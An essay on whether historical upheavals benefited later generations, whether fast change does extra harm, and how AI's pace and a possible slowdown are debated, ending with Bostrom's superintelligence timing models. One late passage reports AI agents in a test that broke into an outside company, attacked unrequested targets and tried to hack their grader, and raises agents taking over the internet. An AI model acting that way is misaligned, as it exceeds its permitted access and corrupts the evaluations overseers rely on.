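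Depressions can also change who is born. If poor couples put off having children in a bad year, that year's babies come from better-off families on average and may turn out healthier for that reason alone. *The Influence of Early-Life Economic Shocks on Aging Outcomes* checked births and deaths among Americans of the Depression years before estimating how much hard times had harmed them. It found lower earnings and more physical limitations around retirement age, among other harms, and concludes that its estimates of the damage are probably too low.

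## Do later generations gain from upheaval?

People who live through an upheaval often lose health, schooling or income that they never recover. A defender of upheaval can accept this but argue that people born afterwards gained. Like Hegel's defence of history, this argument holds only if the gains are real and gentler means could not have produced them. Historians and economists have looked for such gains in art, wages, laws and inventions.

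### The cuckoo clock

The best-known version of the argument comes from Carol Reed's film *The Third Man* (1949). Harry Lime sells stolen, diluted penicillin in occupied Vienna, and children die of meningitis as a result. He tells an old friend that thirty years of murder and bloodshed under the Borgias gave Italy Michelangelo, Leonardo and the Renaissance, while five hundred years of democracy and peace gave Switzerland the cuckoo clock. Orson Welles, who played Lime, wrote the speech and probably took the idea from the painter James McNeill Whistler.

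Lime gets most of his history wrong. Cuckoo clocks come from the Black Forest in Germany. Around 1500, when the Borgias were powerful, Switzerland had one of the most feared armies in Europe. The Renaissance was well under way before Rodrigo Borgia became pope in 1492. Leonardo was forty by then, and had done most of his work up to that point during four decades of relative peace among the Italian states. He gained little from the wars that followed. In 1494 the ruler of Milan sent away the bronze meant for Leonardo's enormous statue of a horse to be cast into cannon, and in 1499 French archers used his clay model for target practice. Switzerland was at peace in 1905, when Albert Einstein published his special theory of relativity while working at the patent office in Bern.

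In a 1975 study, summarized in his *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton examined 127 generations of European history and related the number of eminent creators to political conditions while they were growing up. He separated political fragmentation, the number of independent states, from political instability, meaning coups, assassinations and fights over the succession. In his book *Genius, Creativity, and Leadership* (1984), he reports that fragmentation tended to produce more creators in the next generation and that instability tended to produce fewer, at least in fields such as philosophy and science.

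Having many small states can help artists and writers even when those states are at peace. A painter can choose among several courts, and a writer whose book one prince has banned can have it printed in the next town. Renaissance Italy had both small states and frequent wars between them, so it is easy to credit the wars for its art by mistake.

Simonton's 1976 retest weakened the case for fragmentation, however. He found no statistically significant link between fragmentation and creativity a generation later, although the two still went together within the same generation. He concluded that his original hypothesis was probably too simple.

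His results on war are mixed too. War seemed to encourage scientific discovery in the next generation in England and Russia and to discourage it in Spain, while he found no significant link in Germany or Italy. He had only 14 or 16 periods of 25 years for each country, so chance could easily have produced some of these differences. When he studied ten classical composers, neither wars nor civil disturbances affected how much they wrote, though age and illness did.

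A more robust finding is that a generation has more eminent creators when the previous two generations had more of them for young artists to learn from. Simonton (2014) reports this in *The Course of Cultural Genius* and says researchers later found the same in China and Japan. If so, an upheaval that kills or exiles a city's best painters also deprives the next generation of its teachers. The exiles may teach elsewhere, but then another city benefits.

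*Creativity over time and space* (Serafinelli and Tabellini, 2022) counts the famous artists, scholars, scientists and business people born per thousand inhabitants in European cities from the eleventh century to the nineteenth. This rate rose by about 26% of the average after a city became a commune, a self-governing town that protected trade and personal freedom.

A city might have become both free and creative because it had a class of ambitious merchants. To account for this, Serafinelli and Tabellini predicted each city's status from the share of *other* cities in its region that were communes, because self-government often spread through a whole region at once for reasons that had little to do with any one city's merchants. This method gave a larger increase, about 47%, or roughly 1.4 extra famous people per city per century. The estimate still relies on modern records of who was famous,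 which may favour cities that later historians found interesting.

Neither wages nor city size predicted births of famous people. Florence flourished culturally in hard economic times, while rich Genoa produced little art for centuries, so Lime was right that comfort doesn't guarantee masterpieces. But the evidence doesn't clearly support his suggestion that turmoil produces them. Being plundered in the previous century had no clear effect either way, though only about 2% of the observations involved plunder, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

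Defenders of upheaval can still point out that towns often had to win their freedom from a bishop or lord, and that many got their chance when a war of succession or a weak king left nobody strong enough to stop them. But other lords granted freedom peacefully because they wanted settlers. It seems to have been the freedom that helped artists, and turmoil was only one way for a city to get it.

### Plague, war and equality

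The Black Death of 1347 to 1351 killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans. In England, repeated outbreaks cut the population from nearly 5 million to about 2 million over the next century. With far fewer people to work the land, landlords had to compete for workers. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but workers left for employers who would pay more. By the mid-fifteenth century, a day's wage bought roughly twice as much as it had in the 1340s.

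The survivors themselves waited a long time for this gain because prices rose along with wages. Real wages did not clearly improve until the 1370s. Most of the gain had gone by 1600 because the population grew again in the sixteenth century.

Wages rose in England after the Black Death, but the historian Stuart Borsch argues in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005) that they fell in Egypt, because powerful landholders took more from the remaining peasants and the irrigation system decayed for lack of workers. English workers gained partly because they could leave a bad employer.

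In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel makes the much broader claim that throughout history large falls in inequality have come almost entirely from violent revolutions, the collapse of states, deadly epidemics and wars that mobilised whole societies. In Japan, for example, the richest 1%'s share of all income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945, during a war that killed between two and three million Japanese people. Scheidel does not recommend any of this, and warns readers who want more equality to be careful what they wish for.

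Levelling also does not necessarily make poor people better off. If a landlord's income falls from 100 to 20 and a peasant's from 10 to 8, the landlord goes from earning ten times as much as the peasant to two and a half times as much, but the peasant is hungrier. Many collapsing states have reduced inequality in this way, though the English labourer of 1450 fared much better.

Scheidel's pattern has exceptions in both directions. The plague of 1630 killed about a third of the people in much of northern Italy, but Guido Alfani found no lasting fall in inequality in the tax records. He thinks rich families had learned from earlier plagues to stop inheritances from breaking up their estates. In the 2000s, inequality fell in most of Latin America without a war or a revolution, helped by wider schooling, higher minimum wages and cash payments to poor families. That fall was modest, and the region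 remained very unequal.

Sweden is a harder case for Scheidel. It fought in neither world war, but the share of income going to its richest 1% fell about as far as in countries that fought. He answers that Sweden mobilised for a possible invasion and that the experience helped build its welfare state. Daniel Waldenström disputes the importance of war more generally in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), arguing that wealth in Western countries became more evenly spread mainly because ordinary people acquired houses and pensions.

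Even if Scheidel is right about most of history, that history may be a poor guide to democracies. Before the twentieth century, hardly any government had both a mass electorate and an income tax that could reach the rich. A peasant in 1600 had no peaceful way to reduce inequality, so the absence of peaceful levelling from the record is not strong evidence that it can't work.

### Reform by invasion

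Some upheavals may help by removing people who could block change. Between 1792 and 1815, France took control of much of western and northern Germany. It abolished the guilds and many feudal obligations there, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. In Cologne and Aachen, guild rules had long delayed the use of new textile machines.

*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compared 19 German territories by how many years each had spent under French rule. It measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. It found no sign that French rule had done lasting economic harm, and in many of its estimates the occupied territories urbanised faster after 1850.

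The comparison is informative only if the French didn't pick places that were going to prosper anyway. Acemoglu and his colleagues argue that the French wanted secure borders and a chance to spread the Revolution, and that hardly anyone in 1800 could have foreseen which regions would industrialise. They also used the length of French rule to predict how early each territory reformed, then used those predicted reforms to explain its growth. They meant this to separate the effect of the new laws from that of reforms a growing territory might have chosen for itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) suggest that the Revolution helped because it broke the power of elites who opposed economic change.

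Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject the whole account. They say the study misdated the reforms, and that its model explains nothing once the dates are corrected. In many places French laws were in force for only three to six years, which seems too short to transform an economy fifty years later. They think coal and earlier industry explain which regions pulled ahead. With only 19 territories in the data, a few wrong dates could greatly affect the result, so the French reforms are weak evidence that later generations gain from upheaval.

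But other research gives the argument some support. Donges and co-authors, whom Serafinelli and Tabellini cite, found that German counties whose institutions became more inclusive because of French occupation later produced more patents per person.

How much the reforms depended on conquest is a separate question. After 1815 the old rulers returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and undid most of them. Prussia kept many of the French laws in the Rhineland and had already begun its own reforms, but it had started in earnest after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806. Denmark is a better example of peaceful reform, because in 1788 its government began freeing peasants from the rule that tied them to their landlord's estate, without an invasion or a revolution.

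### The war or the money?

The penicillin that Harry Lime stole was partly a product of the Second World War. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but during the war the American government helped companies learn to make it in quantity. A wartime agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, paid for research on penicillin, radar and much else.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions that this agency funded. They found that its spending started clusters of new technology across the United States, with more high-tech firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because researchers and companies kept gathering where others in their field already worked.

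The whole United States was at war, so the war alone can't explain why some American places and technologies got ahead of others. The funding could explain it, provided that the places the agency favoured wouldn't have grown as fast without it. That suggests a peacetime government could get similar results by spending similar sums on research.

A government at peace might not choose to fund research, though. Before 1940 Washington paid for very little university research, and it took a war to change that. Fear of the Soviet Union was part of the reason for much of its later spending, including the money for the Moon landing. But rivalry and fear can lead governments to fund research without a war, and governments also pay for a good deal of medical research simply because voters want treatments for diseases such as cancer.

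The United States was also unusually lucky that almost all the fighting happened elsewhere, but war could still interrupt invention there. *Innovation in times of Covid-19* (2022) notes that American patent applications and grants fell suddenly in 1918, when the country faced both the First World War and a deadly influenza. It credits the two world wars with speeding up work on aircraft, computers and rockets, but adds that they disrupted many inventors' research and lives.

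German science fared far worse. The Nazis dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger found that departments recovered from the bombing fairly soon, but the loss of scientists still held them back decades later. Some of those scientists went to America, so part of America's apparent gain from upheaval came from Germany.

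### Can later gains make up for earlier losses?

Even if an upheaval brought large and lasting gains that nobody could have had otherwise, it would be unclear whether they justified the harm to the people who lived through it. Nearly all the Rhinelanders whom French soldiers plundered in the 1790s were dead by 1850, when the extra growth is supposed to have begun.

Kant found it strange that earlier generations should build a house for the last to live in. He reasoned that individuals die while the species goes on, so human abilities can develop fully only over many generations. This explains why later people inherit more than earlier ones, but it doesn't justify imposing extra suffering on the builders to finish the house sooner. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who had watched the revolutions of 1848 fail, asked whether people alive at the time should be caryatids, the carved figures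 that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on.

People make sacrifices for their descendants, and we admire them for it. A couple who go without holidays to pay for their daughter's education chose to do so, know roughly what they are giving up, and can stop. A conscript who dies at nineteen in a war that later leads to a better tax system had none of these protections.

Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead. Critics object that the winners seldom pay. Even winners who live a century later can pay, because a government can borrow to compensate the losers immediately and leave the debt to later taxpayers. Britain borrowed in this way to compensate its slave owners, and finished repaying the loan in 2015. A government could do the same for more deserving losers, such as weavers or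 steelworkers, while a new technology makes the country richer. However, borrowing can't compensate people who die in the upheaval.

What philosophers call the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that later people gained from an upheaval at all. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and a great upheaval changes who marries whom and when. Within a few generations of the Black Death, practically everyone born in England owed their existence to it. A ploughman in 1450 earned more than his great-grandfather had, but he couldn't truthfully say that the plague had made him better off, because without it he would never have existed.

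On the person-affecting view, then, the ploughman's wages can't make up for the deaths of 1348, because they benefit nobody who was alive at the time. But the view also implies that if a war left the country in ruins for three hundred years, people born in the last of those centuries would have no complaint, since they too owe their existence to the war. Most people think those later lives would make the war worse, which is a reason to count them in some other way.

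On the impersonal view, they count, but so do the people who would have lived if there had been no plague. If each of England's 4.8 million people had a well-being of 10, and doubling their wages added 5, the total would fall from 48 million to 30 million, because only 2 million people were left. But if medieval lives were so hard that well-being started at only 2, the same gain of 5 would raise the total from 9.6 million to 14 million. The result therefore depends heavily on how good those lives were, which nobody knows, and it still leaves out the suffering of the plague years. Average well-being would be higher after the plague in both cases, but an average also rises when the unhappiest people die.

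The best case for an upheaval may be what it does for people already alive, rather than for later generations. The American Civil War freed nearly four million people, most of whom had been alive when it began. They had a claim to freedom whatever their descendants might gain from it, and the slave states had gone to war rather than risk losing slavery. Brazil abolished slavery without a civil war, by an act of parliament in 1888, but that was 23 years after the United States did, and many Brazilians died enslaved in the meantime.

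## Does the speed of change do harm of its own?

Two countries can go through the same change and end up in the same place, one in ten years and the other in a hundred. If the faster country suffers more only because it changed faster, speed does harm of its own. People who think AI is bound to transform the world may still hope to influence how quickly that happens, and they need to know what a slower pace would gain them.

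### Polanyi on enclosure

In Tudor England many landlords fenced off open fields and common land, often to graze sheep, which needed far fewer workers than grain. Governments repeatedly passed laws against this practice, known as enclosure, but it continued, and nineteenth-century historians dismissed the laws as futile. The economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, replied that a law may be useful even if it only slows a change. He argued that governments often can't choose the direction of a change but may be able to choose its rate, which he considered "often of no less importance" than the direction.

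A villager who lost his land needed time to find other work. The wool trade would eventually employ more spinners and weavers, but families could be ruined first if landlords evicted them faster than those jobs appeared. Polanyi wrote that the result depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment". He believed England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure until it became "socially bearable".

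Polanyi's evidence for this is thin. He concedes that the laws never seemed to seriously obstruct enclosure. Landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and could sometimes avoid the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that landowners enclosed only about 2% of England in the sixteenth century, compared with about 24% in the seventeenth. The Tudor laws may have worked, or fewer landlords may have wanted to enclose than the pamphlets of the time suggested. Either way, nobody can observe whether faster enclosure would have been ruinous, as Polanyi thought.

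### A model of the gap

A simple model makes Polanyi's idea more precise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the *gap* be all the problems that new technology has created and people haven't yet dealt with, such as outdated laws, workers whose skills nobody wants and dangers without safeguards. Each year technology adds *v* to the gap, and institutions close a share *a* of it:

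next year's gap = this year's gap + *v* − *a* × this year's gap

The gap stops growing when it reaches *v*/*a*, because institutions then close as much of it each year as technology adds. If technology adds 1 unit a year and institutions close a fifth of the gap each year, the gap settles at 1/0.2 = 5 units. If technology moves ten times as fast and institutions don't speed up, it settles at 50. To keep it at 5, institutions would have to close a fifth of the gap about every five weeks.

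Change that happens ten times as fast can do the same total harm, because it is also over sooner. Suppose a century's worth of change creates 100 units of problems, and each unit lasts five years on average before it is remedied, whether the change takes a hundred years or ten. If each unit does the same harm for every year it lasts, the total harm is the same at either speed. The same is true even of dangers that could cause an irreversible disaster, as long as each has the same chance of doing so in any given year.

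Speed therefore does additional harm only if problems get worse when they happen at the same time, or if people handle them worse in a hurry. Both seem likely. A town can find work for ten laid-off families more easily than for a thousand, and a government usually handles one crisis better than five at once. If harm rises with the square of the gap, packing the century's changes into a decade makes the total harm about six times as large.

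The model may also overestimate how much institutions can handle, since a busy parliament can't always pass more laws when more are needed. Suppose institutions can deal with at most 1.5 units a year. At the normal pace they have no backlog. At ten times that pace the backlog grows by 8.5 units a year, reaches 85 after a decade, and takes another 57 years to clear even if no new problems arise.

Speed alone is a poor guide to suffering because people's ability to adjust depends on the help they get. East Germany changed faster than Russia after communism, but far fewer people died because West Germany paid for much of the adjustment. The handloom weavers' trade declined slowly, but they still suffered because hardly anyone helped them leave it.

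### Thirteen days in thirty-one hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are mainly concerned that haste harms decisions. They imagine a century in which all events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

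Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The history of the crisis supports him, since most of the president's advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites on the first day and took several days of argument to settle on a naval blockade. In this one case, more time probably made a nuclear war less likely.

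Speeding up the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made no difference if Kennedy's thinking and the telegrams from Moscow had sped up equally. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people remain unable to think any faster.

They expect such an acceleration because the amount of research that AI can do is growing very quickly. By their estimate, AI systems need about a tenth as much computing power each year to do the same work, and the power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could multiply the AI workforce by 25 a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI did about as much research as people do, total research effort would grow many times faster than it does now. The effect would be uneven, because AI can do mathematics without a laboratory, but drug trials would still have to wait for patients to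 respond.

The forecast depends on current trends continuing until AI matches human researchers, and more research doesn't always produce proportionally more technology. Faster progress could still be better overall, since cures would arrive sooner too. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that people would have too little time to learn from mistakes while making many decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to control new weapons or whether digital minds should have rights.

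### Could AI help people keep up?

If AI speeds up technological change, it might also speed up the response to that change. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that very capable AI advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions.

Suppose a safety agency takes twelve months to write a rule. It spends eight months on research and drafting, and four on hearings, negotiation and a vote. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the rule takes 4.8 months, so the agency works 2.5 times as fast. Even if AI did this work instantly, the agency would be only three times as fast. In the model, advisers who made every institution 2.5 times as fast would reduce the gap at tenfold speed from 50 to 20, which is still four times its normal size.

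The agency could go faster by letting AI take over the hearings and negotiations as well. But hearings exist partly so that the people affected can object, and those people would have less control over a rule that machines negotiated among themselves. The people who most need help adjusting might also be the last to get the best advisers.

Some decisions also have to be made before AI advisers are good enough to help with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of agreements to share power after AI surpasses people. Such agreements are presumably easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The paper therefore recommends starting early on laws for new problems, building AI tools for collective decisions before they are urgent, and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI.

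### Will AI spread slowly anyway?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will probably change society gradually, whatever happens in the laboratories. If so, much of the worry about the speed of change is misplaced. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the phrase doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They use it to describe AI today, to predict the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat AI.

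Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives the example of a language model. Somebody has to turn it into a code editor, then individuals start making simple apps with it, and only later do people change how they work to take full advantage of it. A model can do well in an exam long before anyone has made it into a product that a hospital can rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, even once AI is technically capable, it will take decades to spread through fields where mistakes can do serious harm, because organisations and regulators move slowly.

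Electricity followed this course. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American factories made their largest productivity gains from them in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors. The speed that matters in the model is the speed of adoption, and people tend to adopt a technology only as fast as they can adapt to it.

A critic in *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like past technologies. An electric motor can't help design the next one or decide to do something its owner never asked for. Slow adoption also protects people only from harm that depends on adoption. A cautious hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system, but that won't delay a criminal who wants to use AI to break into its records.

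Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor but thought people would cope with it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would probably feel "impressive but manageable". People would be amazed by each new ability, then take it for granted and expect more. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought the world would get rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He ended by hoping that we would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

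Altman is right that people got used to chatbots quickly, but schools, courts and tax systems take years to adjust to a technology that a person can get used to in a few weeks. If progress doubles every year and institutions work at a fixed rate, the gap between them doubles too, however ordinary each new product feels. Altman also cites job change after the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people adapt quickly. But average wages took decades to catch up with output, and many handloom weavers never recovered, so the example supports Polanyi's view much better than Altman's.

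In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman's essay is an attempt to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Altman did say that companies must first solve the problem of getting AI to do what people want. The gentle transition he describes therefore depends on an achievement that nobody can yet guarantee.

### No calm on offer

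Tyler Cowen doesn't expect AI to be adopted slowly or smoothly. He doesn't think "ongoing stasis" is an option, so in a Marginal Revolution post he asks what people will get in return for the disruption. He thinks AI offers cheap intelligence and help against other dangers, and that it might prolong American power. He also thinks China would take the lead if the United States waited, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

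His main historical evidence is the printing press, whose results nobody foresaw but which anyone redoing history would accept "in a heartbeat". He adds that destruction is easier to describe than how a changed world might hold together, so people who try to predict the future in detail talk themselves into pessimism.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He gives the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but that would not be a reason to think we were safe.

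Alexander then tries to find a better version of the argument, which is that AI will probably be safe because none of humanity's hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone. But one could equally count the times that a more intelligent human species has arisen, and in his telling the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second near 100%, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer the first. Calling extinction one possibility among many doesn't make it unlikely either, just as listing 99 harmless reasons for the aliens' visit doesn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%. Alexander put the risk of human extinction from AI at 33%, though he offered no calculation for it.

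These replies give reasons to doubt Cowen's confidence about the outcome, but not his claim that the calm is over. Cowen also argued for going ahead because the alternatives look worse, a reason that doesn't depend on AI being safe. But a society can leave stasis at many different speeds, so a reason to end the calm isn't enough to justify taking the plunge. Printing took generations to change Europe. People who would gladly accept the press again might not accept it if all its effects, including the Thirty Years' War, arrived within a decade.

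### What has happened so far

Events up to the end of 2026 partly test these forecasts. AI companies have changed fast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI companies are the most likely to adopt AI early, and that their forecast of decades concerns fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Amodei agrees that politics moves slowly.

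In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

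The attack is a problem for anyone who relies on slow adoption for safety, because it happened during a test and the victim was an outside company. Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that the damage was small and that the ordinary remedy is better computer security. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was guessing about systems that didn't yet exist, but if he is right, companies have very little time to improve their security.

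Some of the people building AI had already asked for a way to slow it down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported a letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on 28 July. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they said that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier", but didn't say when anyone should use them.

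Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. This is a better argument for delay than a general wish for calm, because it includes a use for the extra time. Slower progress would reduce *v*, and the additional research would raise *a*.

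Also in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost", according to its statement *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the statement on 30 November. It also called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, to be relaxed as safety methods improve, and suggested measuring AI partly by how well it predicts text. Altman's tone had changed since 2025. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him saying he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more."

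On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he called such measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which suggests that its security had not kept up with its models.

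### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

Amodei still opposes a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and outside evaluators stationed at the companies. It would also block models that passed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI notes that he gives no values for them.

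His most specific proposal is a waiting period. After a company built a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days.

A wait like this slows development most when progress is fastest. If a company needs six months to build each model, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would stretch the cycle from 7 days to 97 and cut the pace by more than 90%. Even if development took no time, a company could build at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day one. The wait wouldn't stop a company from making each generation a bigger step,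 or from continuing to use its older models in the meantime.

Some critics think all this is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and that this pushes its rivals to race too.

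Voluntary delays are also hard to sustain, since a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. The US government could remove that disadvantage by making delays mandatory for every company. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages other companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done. But Diario TI reports that he thinks the law should force companies to comply, as it does in aviation and medicine, because a single company that didn't could endanger the public.

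ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China is less likely to overtake the United States under a binding American limit than the usual objection to such a limit suggests. It puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Giving up computing power may also set a company back less than people expect. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about 30% of a step.

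These estimates are uncertain, and a Chinese company that caught up might start to make more discoveries of its own. An agreement between the two countries would be safer, but TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting Chinese access to chips, which may be hard to negotiate. But the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is more cooperation than Cowen expected in 2023. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, after some of their most urgent messages took hours to arrive during the missile crisis the year before.

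## What does a slower, more orderly path cost?

A speed limit on AI would also delay whatever good AI could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill her, but without it the disease will, so she has to decide whether to have surgery and how long to wait for a better surgeon.

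### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, and counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, he supposes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year, and someone who kept that chance for good would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 more years, on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

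(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately then gives people more good years than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters far more. When Bostrom assumes that the launch adds only 20 years, so people live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit drops to 33%.

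This first model has no transition period, since people go straight from their present lives to much longer ones. To include upheaval, suppose that a successful launch brings ten years in which life is half as good as usual (both numbers are invented). Each person then loses the equivalent of five good years. That loss is trivial compared with 1,400 years, and it lowers the limit by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the gain is 20 years, the loss removes a quarter of the benefit and lowers the limit from 33% to 27%.

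So the limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Even if life after the launch were permanently half as good as it is now, the limit would still be 94%. Someone who accepts the 1,400-year figure can dismiss almost any complaint about hardship, lost trades or disorientation.

She can't dismiss deaths as easily, because anyone who dies in the upheaval loses 1,400 years instead of 40. Russia had an estimated 4 million extra deaths in the early 1990s among 148 million people, or 2.7%. If the arrival of superintelligence were equally deadly, each person would lose an average of 38 years, far more than from the ten bad years. About 0.75% of the world's population now dies each year, so waiting about three and a half years would be worthwhile if it prevented an upheaval that deadly.

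The 1,400 years also matter less to people who care more about the next decade than about one nine centuries away. Suppose they discount each later year by 3%. Forty years of remaining life expectancy are then worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The limit for launching immediately falls from 97% to 44%. The ten bad years come first, when years count most, so they cancel about 30% of the gain. The harm from upheaval is therefore small compared with the gain only for someone who cares about very distant years of her life almost as much as about the next few.

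### How long to wait

In practice people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that their work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls, the delay that gives people the most years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

When this comes out negative, the best delay is zero.

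In the formula, each year of waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die that year who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, but an immediate launch would have had an even chance of killing them, so waiting reduces the expected share of people who live to benefit by only about 1.25 points. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly gain and loss are equal, which happens after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19%.

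| Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays in Bostrom's results occur when risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it is extremely slow, people gain little by waiting for it.

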